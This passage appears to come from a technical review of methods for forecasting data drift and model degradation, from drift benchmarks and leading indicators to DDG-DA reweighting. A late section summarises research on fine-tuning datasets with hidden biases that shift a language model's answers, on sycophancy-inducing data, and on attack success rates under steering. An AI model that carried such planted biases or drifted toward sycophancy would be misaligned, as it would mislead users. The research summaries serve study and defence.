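Standard forecasting benchmarks also contain less drift than their use in drift research suggests. *Black-Mamba* (Soriano, Tonellotto and Gotta, 2026) checked eight of them by training one model on the initial period and another on the first half of a later window. Both were then tested on the second half of that window. The check looked for windows where the first model had degraded and the second did better. Only two datasets, exchange rates and road traffic, showed material drift. Of the four datasets on electricity transformers, one was inconclusive and three showed no material drift. Neither did the electricity use dataset or the weather dataset, which ran from 2003 to 2026.

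A verdict of "no material drift" doesn't mean there is nothing to forecast, because this check can miss drift in two ways. The local model learns from only half a window of data, so it may perform worse than the old model even when conditions have changed. The check is also weak at finding recurring drift. When Soriano and colleagues applied it to seven artificial datasets with built-in drift, the results were inconclusive for the two in which earlier conditions returned, because the old model became useful again.

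Exchange rates had by far the strongest drift, but adapting to it didn't help. Averaged over four forecast horizons, the mean squared error was 0.761 for a frozen model and 0.766 for the same model when it was constantly updated. A simple linear model based on the latest observed value did better than both, at 0.659. Exchange rates therefore behave like the data in the invented example. They move a long way from where they started, but their past movements give little guide to the next one.

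### Few independent events

A yearly pattern needs several years of data before anyone can test it, and most of these records are too short.

| Record | Period covered | Complete years |
|---|---|---|
| Basel weather, Vela and colleagues | 2010–2020 | About 10 |
| Veterans Affairs hospitals, Davis and colleagues | 2003 admissions and nine later years | About 10 |
| Insurance claims, Ji and colleagues | Yearly comparisons, 2015–2020 | 6 |
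| Four clinical systems, Kopanitsa | 18–24 months | 1–2 |
| ING machines, Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues | February–November 2023 | 0 |
| Alibaba workloads, Miao and colleagues | 8 days | 0 |

Adding models or simulations doesn't make up for having too few years of data. The 20,000 deployments that Vela and colleagues simulated for each pair reuse the same stretch of history. Their 15 airports share many of the same storms and holidays, and their 11 stocks share the same market. In the claims data, the 62 shifts of 2020 are mostly effects of one pandemic. Machine 5 at ING had trouble with processor use and memory in the same weeks, probably because of a single event.

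Even a perfect record over a few years is weak evidence that drift is regular. If error rose in December in only 55% of years, a forecast of a December rise would still be right five years in a row about 5% of the time.

Choosing the pattern after seeing the data makes the evidence weaker still. If a model's worst month each year is purely random, the chance that it falls in December three years running is 1 in 1,728, but the chance that it falls in the same month three years running, for any month, is 1 in 144. The chance that at least two of the three years share a worst month is about 24%. An organisation with 50 unrelated models could expect about 12 such coincidences, each of which might look like a seasonal effect. Plots of past drift, such as the paths that Li and colleagues show for DDG-DA, can suggest a pattern worth testing, but that pattern may also be a coincidence.

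Causes are also easier to see afterwards. The drift that followed when laboratories changed a formula looks predictable once someone knows about the change, but the claims data contain thousands of other features whose changes might have caused drift and didn't. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only in retrospect, and that detecting shifts as they happen is harder because outcomes arrive late.

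Choices about what to study and publish can make drift look more or less regular than it is. Vela and colleagues left out data with abrupt changes, and Kopanitsa left out systems that their operators retrained or adjusted during the study. Models that fail suddenly may also be withdrawn before anyone can build a long record of them. Ji and colleagues mention that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alert after it began giving spurious warnings in April 2020. Long records may therefore contain too few sudden failures relative to gradual ageing.

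Research on adaptation methods has the opposite bias, because a new method looks useful only if there is drift to adapt to. Researchers therefore have reason to pick datasets that drift or to add drift themselves, and little reason to publish studies of data that doesn't drift. The findings of little drift in *AdaptLSTM* and *Black-Mamba* are more credible because both papers propose adaptation methods, which would have looked more useful if there had been more drift. Both papers report the details in an appendix.

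## Signals that come before a loss of accuracy

When drift follows no clear cycle or trend, a forecast needs other evidence. A leading indicator is an observable quantity that changes before the drift or degradation it predicts. For example, shops may report data breaches weeks before thieves use the stolen card numbers, so a bank could watch the number of reports.

### The test of a leading indicator

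A leading indicator has to meet three conditions. Its value must be available when the bank makes its decision. It must change before the target does, whether the target is the data distribution or the model's error. And a forecast that uses it must be more accurate than one made from past errors alone.

Late labels make the second condition easy to misjudge. In the earlier example, thieves adopt a new tactic on 10 May, and the first labels showing it arrive on 9 June. A signal that changes on 15 May comes 25 days before the labels but five days after the losses begin. It would still be useful for estimating current accuracy, but it would not be a forecast.

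The bank can check the third condition by backtesting two forecasts of the model's error. One uses only the errors known by the decision date, and the other also uses the signal. The signal passes if the second forecast is reliably more accurate. Economists call this a test of Granger causality, although passing it doesn't show that the signal causes the errors. Past errors alone can predict future errors well, and *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2026) trains a retraining trigger on them.

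Three numbers describe how well an indicator works. Lead time is the interval between the warning and the loss of accuracy. Precision is the share of warnings followed by a loss within a stated period, and hit rate is the share of losses preceded by a warning.

Suppose accuracy drops sharply in 6 of 60 months. An indicator gives ten warnings, and four of them come the month before a drop. Its precision is 40% (four of ten warnings) and its hit rate is 67% (four of six drops). Ten random warnings would average a precision of 10% and a hit rate of 17%. An indicator that gave a warning every month would have a perfect hit rate but a precision of only 10%, so neither number is enough by itself.

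The stated period matters too, because if drops occur independently with a 10% chance each month, a drop follows a random warning within six months about 47% of the time. A lead time is useful only if it exceeds the time the bank needs to respond. Two weeks may be long enough to assign more investigators but too short to train and check a new model.

### Falling confidence in correct predictions

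A model's confidence can fall before its decisions change. Suppose a fraud model gives a certain kind of genuine payment a 95% probability of being genuine. As shopping habits change, the probability falls to 80% and then 60%. The model still classifies these payments correctly, so the error rate doesn't rise until the probability drops below 50%.

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty*, build a drift detector on this idea. Their Prediction Uncertainty Index, or PU-index, for one case is

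u = 1 − f_y(x),

where f_y(x) is the probability that the model gives to the true class y. In the example, the index rises from 0.05 to 0.40 before the first error.

The detector splits the recent data into an older and a newer window, trying every possible split point. It sorts the correctly classified cases into bins by PU-index and puts all the misclassified cases into one more bin. A chi-square test checks whether the two windows have the same proportion of cases in each bin. The detector raises an alarm if the smallest p-value across all splits is below a threshold.

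Lu, Lu and colleagues prove that two windows with identical histograms of this kind must have the same error rate, but windows with the same error rate can have different histograms. In their counterexample, both windows have an error rate of 50%, but the index is always below 0.1 or above 0.9 in one window and between 0.1 and 0.2 or between 0.8 and 0.9 in the other. The index can therefore reveal a change that does not affect the error rate.

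They conclude that the index is at least as sensitive as the error rate, but the theorem doesn't establish this for real samples. The theorem holds because one bin contains all the errors, so the histogram includes the error rate. With limited data, the extra bins can make a change in that rate harder to detect. Suppose the model makes 100 errors in the first 1,000 cases and 130 in the next 1,000, while the spread of confidence among correct predictions stays the same. The chi-square statistic is 4.42 whether the test uses the error rate alone or a histogram with six bins. This exceeds the 5% threshold for the error rate test (3.84) but not for the six-bin test (11.07).

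Searching over split points makes false alarms more likely, because each additional test can produce one. Lu, Lu and colleagues don't correct for this, and they say their threshold controls the false-alarm rate only for each individual test.

In experiments, the detector triggered updates to three kinds of classifier on real and artificial data. When the classifiers also learned from each new batch, a version of the detector came first in 17 of 24 comparisons with seven older detectors. On electricity data, a neural network reached 74.9% accuracy with the new detector and 72.3% with the best older one. The ranking favored the new detector because it included three versions of it, each with a different threshold, and only one version of each older detector. If all ten versions were equally good, one of those three would come first in about seven of 24 comparisons. In a separate comparison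 with newer methods, the new detector reached 64.6% accuracy on airline data, behind the best method's 70.0%.

The PU-index detects drift early rather than forecasting it. It needs the true label, so at the bank it couldn't show the effect of the new tactic before 9 June. It also has no horizon, since a fall in confidence might stop before errors appear. The experiments measured the accuracy of the updated classifiers, which doesn't show how far ahead of a loss of accuracy the alarms came.

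Indicators that need no labels avoid the delay of waiting for them but can be unreliable. *McUDI* (2024) tests one such indicator on models that predict computer failures. The indicator's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on periods with and without drift, was 0.57 on disk data and 0.42 on a second dataset, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Some signals are specific to a type of business. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) suggests watching how far ahead travellers book, because a model that predicts total demand from early bookings will fail if people start to book later. This change could be visible before the affected trips take place, but it may be hard to interpret. If bookings for July are low in May, fewer people may be planning to travel, or the same number may be planning to book later.

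### Rising variance before a tipping point

Researchers who study abrupt changes in ecosystems and the climate use another kind of signal. As some systems approach a tipping point, they recover more slowly from small disturbances, which is known as critical slowing down. A simple model is

xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + noise,

where x is the distance from the system's normal state. A value of a close to 1 means slow recovery. The correlation between successive values is a, and the variance of x is the noise variance divided by 1 − a². If a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples, so rising variance and correlation may come before the tipping point.

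Tests of whether these statistics can warn of falling model accuracy are hard to find. *Learning from the past* (2024) compares them with trained classifiers on data from geology, climate, sociology and cardiology, and notes that researchers have found many limitations in the general-purpose statistics. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) applies them to the practice scores of human students. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) tracks variance in AI agents, but to find unreliable behaviour that doesn't show in an average, not to predict a tipping point.

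The method may not transfer easily. Titus and Gelbaum (2019) show in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* that variance and correlation can fall before some transitions, so an organisation would need to know which pattern to look for. A sudden change in the law may also involve no gradual approach to a tipping point.

For a classifier, rising variance may also give no information beyond the error rate. If each prediction is wrong with probability p, the variance of the errors is p(1 − p). When the error rate rises from 5% to 10%, this variance rises from 0.048 to 0.090. The variance would fail the third condition, because anyone who knows the error rate can calculate it.

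### Causes outside the data

Weather, prices, holidays and policy changes can all lead to drift, but organisations learn about some of them earlier than others. A retailer knows the date of a holiday years ahead. An electricity company has a usable weather forecast several days ahead, and a shop may learn of a competitor's price cut only when it happens.

A backtest should use only data that was available when the warning would have been issued. For example, an electricity company testing a three-day warning system should use the weather forecasts issued three days ahead, not the recorded temperatures, which nobody knew at the time. Agencies often revise economic statistics after publication, so the test should use the figures available on the date of the warning.

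Some outside causes of drift can be used as inputs to the model, as the date can for seasonal drift. *DriftGuard* (2026), a system for forecasting demand in supply chains, uses holidays and promotional periods as inputs.

An outside cause is more useful as a warning when it pushes inputs beyond the range of the training data. Suppose an electricity company's training data contain no day hotter than 38°C and the forecast for Friday is 42°C. The company knows that the model will have to extrapolate on Friday. It doesn't know how large the error will be, but it can arrange extra reserve capacity or ask a specialist to check the model's predictions.

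Searching a large collection of outside data for an indicator carries the same risk of finding a coincidental match as searching past drift for a pattern. An organisation should therefore test any promising series on data from a later period that was not used to choose it.

### Announced changes in what a label means

Sometimes the correct label changes because somebody redefines it. Suppose a bank classes every payment above 5,000 units as suspicious, then lowers the limit to 3,000. Payments between the two limits now have a different label, although the payments themselves haven't changed. The bank knows the new rule, so it doesn't need to infer it from a model's mistakes.

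*Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, 2026) develops a method for such situations. The method compares the old and new rules to find where they differ, then uses stored records of how each past case received its label to find the cases that the revision could affect. For example, if a rule requires two conditions and a case fails the unchanged one, changing the other can't alter its label. The method relabels the affected cases and trains the model further on them, along with a sample of unaffected cases to preserve what it has already learned.

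Lamaakal tested the method on simulated mobile payments, census records, network traffic and scientific citations. These are average results for five kinds of revision:

| Method | Accuracy | Past records processed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model | 82.7% | 0% | 0 s |
| Detect drift, then retrain | 87.6% | 28.4% | 441 s |
| Lamaakal's method | 92.3% | 14.7% | 179 s |
| Relabel everything and retrain | 92.8% | 100% | 993 s |

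Most of the gain in accuracy comes from knowing the new rule. Relabelling everything is slightly more accurate than Lamaakal's method and needs no record of how past cases got their labels. Lamaakal's method is faster, but this advantage shrinks when a revision affects most of the data. If the records are incomplete, the method has to re-examine more cases. If a rule depends on expert judgement, people must label some cases by hand.

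Lamaakal proves that the method can find every affected case if it excludes only cases whose labels can't change, but in experiments it found 94.6% of the affected cases. It found 98.4% without the step that certifies cases as safe to exclude, which suggests that this step wrongly excluded some affected cases.

An announcement can meet all three conditions for a leading indicator if it comes before the rule takes effect. Past errors contain no information about a rule not yet applied, and the notice period is the lead time. However, Lamaakal constructed the benchmark's rule revisions, such as moving a threshold from the 75th percentile to the 60th. A real announcement may be less precise, and it may also change behaviour. For instance, customers might split large payments to stay below the new limit, which relabelling old payments can't show.

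The insurance records described earlier contain a real example of this, a change in the formula for estimating kidney function. An organisation that knew about the new formula could have used it to recalculate the old results before its models received any new ones.

### How long a fact will stay true

A language model learns facts as they stood when its training data ended, so some of its answers go out of date. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) describes a second model that estimates how long a fact will remain true. This second model learns from a database of dated facts and news articles that mention durations.

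Their system uses the estimate to lower the language model's confidence in answers that have probably changed. If c is the original confidence, d is the fact's duration and m is the time since training, the new confidence is

c × P(d ≥ m).

For example, an answer with 80% confidence and a 70% chance of lasting at least three years would have 56% confidence after three years.

Zhang and Choi tested this on 322 questions with answers from 2018 and 2021. The answer had changed for 157 of them. The duration model came within three years of the correct duration for 65% of facts, compared with 11% for a baseline that always predicts the average.

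The adjustment also reduced calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For T5, a model that answers from memory, the error fell from 0.265 to 0.131. Perfect knowledge of which answers had changed would have reduced it to 0.116. For a system that searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, the error fell from 0.433 to 0.235.

Much of this improvement came from lowering confidence overall. When Zhang and Choi lowered confidence by an equal amount on every answer, keeping the total reduction the same, the calibration error fell to 0.180 for T5 and 0.259 for the search system. These drops are about 63% and 88% of the full improvement. The individual estimates reduced the error further, but they barely changed T5's ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

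The estimates can also guide when to look up an answer. T5 answered 17.4% of the questions correctly without searching, and the search system answered 19.6% correctly using a 2021 copy of Wikipedia. Searching only when T5's answer had probably expired gave 20.5% accuracy and required searches for 45.7% of the questions. This is only about three more correct answers than always searching, so it is weak evidence of better accuracy, but it avoided more than half of the searches.

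The method also ignores when a fact became true. An official who begins a four-year term in 2017 has three years left in 2018, but the system treats the answer as valid for another four. The test covers only one gap, from 2018 to 2021, so it can't show whether the forecasts work equally well at other horizons.

Later work often addresses the simpler question of whether an answer will change at all. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) classifies questions as "evergreen" if their answers stay the same and "mutable" if they change. Its classifier achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.906 across seven languages. GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model, scored 0.807. The language models' uncertainty correlated only weakly with whether an answer would change (0.17 to 0.35). Unlike a duration estimate, the label "mutable" doesn't show whether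 an answer will expire next week or in ten years.

A duration forecast also covers only errors in answers that used to be correct. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) separates these from answers that were never correct, which an expiry date cannot help with.

The form of a warning also affects whether a model acts on it. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested language models with old evidence, either before or after newer findings had replaced it. Changing only the stated date had little effect on whether the models relied on the evidence. When the prompt explicitly stated when the evidence stopped being valid, one large model, Qwen-72B, switched correctly in all 50 cases. These validity limits came from verified sources. A system that used predictions of how long evidence stays valid would also be affected by errors in those predictions.

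### Predicting how training will change a model

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, can change a language model's behaviour in unintended ways. The cause is the training itself, not a change in the world as in ordinary drift, so developers can reject a suspicious dataset or train a test copy and measure what happens. A bank can't test its model in advance on next year's economic conditions.

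Persona vectors, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, are one way to predict drift. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method starts with a description of a trait, such as sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). It then averages the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, over responses that show the trait and over responses that don't. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages.

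To screen training data, developers measure how far an example moves the activations in this direction:

score = (a_example − a_base) · v / ‖v‖,

where a_example represents the training example and a_base the model's usual activations. A high score means that training on the example is likely to strengthen the trait. The textbook notes that this can identify harmful examples that ordinary content filters miss.

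Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, test a related method that doesn't require a chosen trait. They average the activations that a dataset produces, add a multiple of this average to an untrained copy of the model's activations, and observe how its answers change. Their datasets contained hidden biases towards particular answers but no obvious references to them. For the model Qwen3-14B, the share of answers that named each target was:

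| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method's forecasts were close for pandas and the UK, far too low for Reagan, and in the wrong direction for New York. Their average error was 40.5 percentage points, compared with 46.0 for a forecast of no change.

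The choice of multiplier may explain part of the failure. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the "best result", which in their safety tests meant the highest figure. If they used the same rule here, the method could never predict a fall, because a multiplier of 0 gives the original behaviour and the highest figure cannot be lower than that. The prediction took about 450 seconds of computing time and fine-tuning took 1,708 to 2,519 seconds, so developers could fine-tune a copy of a model this size and test it instead.

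If developers expect a harmful shift but still want to use the data, they can try preventative steering, which adds the persona vector to the model's activations during fine-tuning. Because the vector already supplies the trait, fine-tuning doesn't have to change the model's parameters as much to produce it. The developers remove the vector when training ends.

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on three models, using data that encouraged either sycophancy or hallucination (inventing false information). Without steering, fine-tuning raised trait scores to 89–100%. The strongest steering lowered sycophancy scores to 28–76%, but hallucination scores only to 70–95%.

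Steering also affected how often the models complied with harmful requests, even though their scores on a general knowledge test changed little. On the safety test HarmBench, steering against hallucination reduced the success rate of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 61.0% to 22.0%. Steering against sycophancy raised it from 8.2% to 11.9% on the same model. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the smaller change may be due to chance. Developers who checked only the target trait and general knowledge would have missed both changes.

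## Forecasting the next data distribution from past ones

A bank without a leading indicator can still look for patterns in its own past data. Some methods divide the past into a few recurring conditions and forecast which one comes next. Others forecast a mixture of past data, giving more weight to the data most likely to resemble the coming period. Both approaches assume that the future will repeat or recombine conditions found in the bank's past data.

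### Anticipating which condition returns

*Combining proactive and reactive predictions for data streams* (Yang, Wu and Zhu, 2005) proposed an early method for recurring conditions. Their longer paper, *Mining in Anticipation for Concept Change* (2006), calls the system RePro.

RePro condenses the raw data into a history of conditions, treating sufficiently similar stretches as the same condition. It then learns how often each condition has followed each of the others. While the current condition lasts, RePro predicts the next one and prepares a model for it. If the forecast is right, RePro switches to that model as soon as the condition changes. Otherwise, it falls back on the reactive approach of adapting a model to the new data.

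RePro forecasts which condition will come next but not when, so it still has to detect the change. Li and colleagues therefore don't count it as a method for predictable drift, and they describe it as choosing the new model from a small window of data after the change. Yang and colleagues say the preparation happens earlier, but in both accounts the new model is used only after the change. If labels arrive 30 days late, even a correct forecast of thieves' next tactic doesn't help for the first 30 days unless the inputs reveal the switch sooner.

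Yang and colleagues compared RePro with older methods on artificial data and 36 real data streams, and recommend it. Some details of the comparison favoured RePro. One rival was too slow for the real streams, so the researchers substituted a faster version. Another, a decision tree that updates itself, sometimes made more errors than in its original evaluation because each condition in the new tests lasted less time. Short-lived conditions suit a system like RePro, which can switch to a ready-made model.

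Research on anticipation continues. Cano, Aguiar and Cano (2026), in *Anticipating to Change*, propose a proactive approach to adapting to drift in data streams.

### Recognising a condition

To count how often one condition follows another, a system must identify whether two stretches of data show the same condition. *Fingerprinting Concepts in Data Streams with Supervised and Unsupervised Meta-Information* (2026) proposes storing a "fingerprint" of each condition and comparing later data with it. The system can then record when each condition recurs, which provides the history needed to forecast transitions.

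Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Recall or Relearn?*, use the model's own errors instead. Their method, MICE, works with a tabular foundation model, a pretrained model that makes predictions from a set of labelled rows and needs no retraining. To store a condition, MICE keeps some of its rows. When a new segment of data ends, MICE calculates

extra error = (error on the segment using stored rows) − (error on the segment using its own rows).

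The second error comes from cross-validation, so the model never predicts a row it was trained on. If the extra error for the best-matching stored condition is at most two percentage points, MICE adds the segment to that condition. Otherwise, it starts a new condition.

Using stored rows can lower accuracy when the system misjudges where a condition begins. In one test, Wu and colleagues cut eight artificial streams into segments of 500 rows. When the cuts matched the true changes, using stored rows was 3.09 points more accurate than emptying the model's memory after each detected change. When the true changes fell 200 rows into the segments, some segments mixed rows from two conditions with conflicting rules, and using stored rows was 3.67 points less accurate than emptying the memory.

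### An example with three conditions

In this invented example, thieves use one of three tactics each month, and the bank stores a model for each tactic. The table gives the probability of each tactic next month. The last column, calculated from these probabilities, shows how often each tactic occurs in the long run.

| This month | A next month | B next month | C next month | Share of months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
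| A | 80% | 15% | 5% | 48% |
| B | 10% | 70% | 20% | 31% |
| C | 30% | 10% | 60% | 21% |

If the bank knows the current tactic, the best single forecast is always "no change", which is also the latest-model baseline, so the table doesn't improve the choice of model to deploy. But that forecast is wrong in 27% of months, and the table does show which spare model to prepare.

After A, the bank should prepare the model for B, because three in four changes from A lead to B. After B, it should prepare the model for C, which is right for two in three changes, and after C, the model for A, which is right for three in four. Across all changes, the prepared model is wrong 28% of the time. In 7.6% of months, neither the model in use nor the prepared one is right, compared with 13.7% if the bank randomly chooses which model to prepare.

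Late labels can change which model the bank should deploy. Suppose the newest labels show last month's tactic, so the bank has to forecast two months ahead. If last month's tactic was C, the probabilities for next month are 43% for A, 39.5% for C and 17.5% for B. The bank should deploy the model for A, even though C is the last tactic it observed. The forecast beats the baseline in this case, but the overall gain is tiny, from 56.6% of months right to 57.4%. Even with the best spare, the bank now lacks the right model in 15% of months, about twice as many as before.

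These figures also assume that the bank knows the true probabilities. In five years it would see only about 16 changes, or five or six from each tactic. If it sees five changes from B, there is a 21% chance that most of them led to A and the bank would prepare the wrong spare. This problem gets worse with more conditions, since three conditions have six possible changes between them but ten have 90. The table also leaves out any tactic that nobody has used yet.

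### What a correct forecast is worth

Preparing a stored model helps only if relearning the condition would take a while. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the model learned some artificial conditions from 50 rows but needed more than 1,000 for others.

They also measured accuracy just after an old condition returned, on three artificial streams. A model that used only the latest rows was right 17–51% of the time over the next five batches. Clearing those rows when a detector flagged the change raised accuracy to 81–88%, and using stored rows from the same condition raised it to at least 99%. Most of the improvement therefore came from discarding misleading data, which requires no record of past conditions.

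Wu and colleagues prove a formula for the advantage of recalling a condition over relearning it. Suppose the condition lasts for J batches of B rows. Let s be the accuracy with stored rows, and a(n) the accuracy after relearning from n rows. If the model's memory can hold all the new rows, the average gain is

(1/J) · Σ max(0, s − a(jB)), summed from j = 1 to J − 1,

plus a separate term for the first batch. The result requires stored rows from one condition only, and the best set of rows must be clearly ahead on each labelled batch.

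For example, suppose a condition lasts for ten batches of 100 rows and the stored model for it is 95% accurate. If relearning gives 75%, 80%, 84%, 87%, 89%, 91%, 92%, 93% and 94% accuracy in batches two to ten, the gaps add up to 70 points, so recalling the stored model raises average accuracy over the ten batches by 7 points. If relearning reaches 94% after one batch and 95% after two, recalling the stored model raises the average by only 0.1 points.

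MICE gives most weight to whichever set of rows did best on the latest labelled batch, so it can recognise a returning condition one batch after the change, without forecasting. A correct forecast would improve on this only during the first batch after the change. If the old rows give 30% accuracy in that batch and the stored rows give 95%, the forecast adds 65 percentage points for one batch, or 6.5 points averaged over ten. If labels took three batches to arrive, the gain would be about three times as large, but late labels also make a forecast less likely to be correct, as in the three-tactic example.

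With automatically detected segments, MICE was more accurate than emptying the memory on 70 of 72 artificial streams. On 29 real streams, it had the highest average accuracy of the methods tested and beat using the latest rows on 24. A forecast of recurring conditions should therefore have to beat both this kind of quick recall and the latest-model baseline.

### Forecasting when the next change comes

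RePro does not predict when the next change will happen. *Proactive Drift Detection* (Chen, Koh and Riddle, 2016) forecasts the timing, but not which condition will follow. *Characterizing Drifts for Proactive Drift Detection in Data Streams* (Chen, 2016) describes the method in more detail.

The method takes the intervals between a drift detector's past alarms and finds points where the variability of these intervals shifts. It treats the intervals between two such points as one pattern. A probabilistic network records how often each pattern follows each of the others. The method then uses the current pattern and the likely next one to estimate when the next drift will come.

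Earlier work predicted the next drift from the average interval between drifts, which can be inaccurate. Suppose drift occurs every 30 days during one part of the year and every 150 days during the rest, with equal numbers of both intervals. The average is 90 days, so a forecast based on it is wrong by 60 days every time. A forecaster that recognises the two patterns can be right except when the pattern changes.

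Chen uses the forecast to improve a drift detector, not to change the model in advance. The detector, PROSEED, searches less intensively when the forecast shows that drift is unlikely, so it raises fewer false alarms. This matters with large volumes of data, because a detector with a 1% false alarm rate that checks 1,000 cases a day would raise about ten false alarms daily. However, searching less could delay the discovery of a drift that doesn't follow the pattern of past ones.

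In Chen's experiments, the method learned the patterns in artificial streams built to contain them, and PROSEED raised fewer false alarms on those streams. The method is harder to test on real data because nobody knows when the true drifts occurred. In another of Chen's experiments, three detectors found 14, 173 and 384 drifts in the same airline data, yet the classifiers retrained after their alarms were all 65–66% accurate. A forecaster would learn a very different history from each detector's alarms. It could accurately predict when that detector will next raise an alarm without showing when the model will need to change.

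### Forecasting a mixture of past data

The methods above need a list of separate conditions, but many changes fall between those conditions. A week in April, for example, may resemble both winter and summer. DDG-DA, from Li and colleagues, gives every past example a weight instead of using a list. The weighted examples serve as the forecast of the next distribution, and an ordinary model trains on them.

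DDG-DA measures how similar each short stretch of past data is to a series of recent periods. A forecaster converts these similarities into a weight for each stretch. It might learn to give an earlier stretch more weight when recent data have become steadily more like it.

The forecaster learns from earlier retraining dates, called tasks, for which Li and colleagues already know what came next.

#### From distributions to squared error

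The aim is to make the weighted history as close as possible to the next period. Li and colleagues measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Write p_next for the next period's distribution and p_w for the weighted history. The divergence between the joint distributions splits into two parts:

KL(p_next(x, y) ‖ p_w(x, y)) = KL(p_next(x) ‖ p_w(x)) + E[KL(p_next(y | x) ‖ p_w(y | x))],

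where the expectation is over the next period's inputs. Li and colleagues assume that the inputs differ little and drop the part that compares p(x). This leaves only concept drift in the narrow sense.

They then assume that outcomes follow a normal distribution around their expected value, with the same constant spread σ in both cases. If μ_next(x) and μ_w(x) are the expected outcomes for input x, the divergence between the two normal distributions is

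(μ_next(x) − μ_w(x))² / (2σ²).

The true value of μ_next(x) is unknown even after the period ends, but the outcomes y are available for past tasks. On average, (y − μ_w(x))² equals (μ_next(x) − μ_w(x))² + σ². The weights don't affect σ², so choosing them to minimise the squared error on the outcomes also minimises the divergence.

This makes the problem much easier, but the forecast covers only expected outcomes, and two distributions can share those and still differ in other ways. If half of past electricity readings were 80 units and half were 120, DDG-DA would treat them as a perfect match for a period in which every reading is 100, because the averages are equal.

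The assumption that the input distribution stays the same over time is also doubtful for seasonal data. The inputs in the solar experiment include past irradiance and sky-image features, which vary over the year. This weakens the claim that DDG-DA forecasts the full distribution, but it doesn't weaken the backtest results, which measure the final model's error directly.

#### Optimising at two levels

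The forecaster has to learn which weights lead to a good model, but a model's quality is known only after it is trained. This creates two nested problems: the inner problem is to train a model on the weighted history, and the outer problem is to adjust the forecaster so that the trained model has low error in the next period.

Repeating the inner training for every small adjustment would be expensive, and most training procedures don't give an exact formula for how the model depends on the weights. Li and colleagues therefore use a simple linear model as a stand-in, or proxy. It predicts xφ, and its best parameters have a closed-form solution:

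φ = (XᵀQX)⁻¹XᵀQy.

Here X contains the past inputs, y the past outcomes, and Q the weights on its diagonal. The outer problem is to choose the forecaster's parameters Θ, which determine Q, to minimise

Σ (xφ − y)²

over the examples that followed each past retraining date. Because φ is an explicit formula, ordinary gradient descent can calculate how a small change in Θ would affect this error.

The forecaster needs the proxy only during training. Afterwards, the forecaster produces weights for the current history, and the bank can train any model that accepts weighted or resampled data. Li and colleagues also tried a neural network as the proxy, training it for a fixed number of steps instead of fitting it with a formula. On stock data it did slightly worse than the linear proxy, and its results depended on the number of steps.

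To see how the weights work, suppose there is one input, the slope φ was 2 in one past period and 4 in another, and the inputs had the same distribution in both. If the second period gets a share w of the total weight, the fitted slope is 2(1 − w) + 4w. If the next period's slope is 3.5, the best share is 75%.

The same share is best when the next slope will be either 2 or 4, with a 75% chance of 4. The expected squared error in the slope is then 0.75, compared with 1 if the bank weighted both periods equally or used only the second. DDG-DA can therefore hedge by combining past periods when the next slope is uncertain, whereas a system that switches to a single stored model has to rely on that model's forecast.

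### The backtests

Li and colleagues tested DDG-DA on Chinese stocks, the electricity use of 370 customers, and solar irradiance. They retrained the models every 20 trading days for stocks and every seven days for the other two tasks. Each retraining could use up to two years of history for stocks and one year for the other two.

The main comparison used LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. For stocks, the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of returns, so higher is better. The electricity figures are total absolute error as a share of total use, and the solar figures are mean absolute error.

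| Method | Stocks | Electricity | Solar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling retraining, equal weights | 0.1178 | 0.1877 | 21.77 |
| Older data lose weight linearly | 0.1227 | 0.1843 | 21.69 |
| Older data lose weight exponentially | 0.1234 | 0.1839 | 21.68 |
| Adaptive random forest | 0.1240 | 0.1733 | 21.10 |
| DDG-DA | 0.1312 | 0.1622 | 18.80 |

The adaptive random forest is a different model that replaces its trees when it detects drift. DDG-DA did best on all three tasks, with errors about 14% lower than rolling retraining for both electricity and solar irradiance. It took only 8–17% longer to run.

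In a simulated stock portfolio, DDG-DA's annual return after trading costs was 25.7% above the market index, compared with 17.5% for rolling retraining and 21.6% for Condor, which reuses old models and was the strongest competing method on stocks.

LightGBM shows DDG-DA at its best on electricity. Li and colleagues repeated the tests with six other models, and the gains over exponential weighting were usually much smaller:

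| Model | Electricity, exponential weights | Electricity, DDG-DA | Reduction in error | Reduction in solar error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.2009 | 0.1973 | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| MLP | 0.1898 | 0.1882 | 0.8% | 5.9% |
| LightGBM | 0.1839 | 0.1622 | 11.8% | 13.3% |
| CatBoost | 0.1884 | 0.1811 | 3.9% | 0.6% |
| LSTM | 0.1370 | 0.1298 | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| GRU | 0.1281 | 0.1250 | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| ALSTM | 0.1224 | 0.1217 | 0.6% | 12.6% |

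The median reduction is 2.4% for electricity and 4.0% for solar irradiance. Every model improved on both tasks, but the seven results for each task are not independent because they come from the same data. The results also include no error ranges, so it is hard to tell whether a gain of 0.6% is more than chance.

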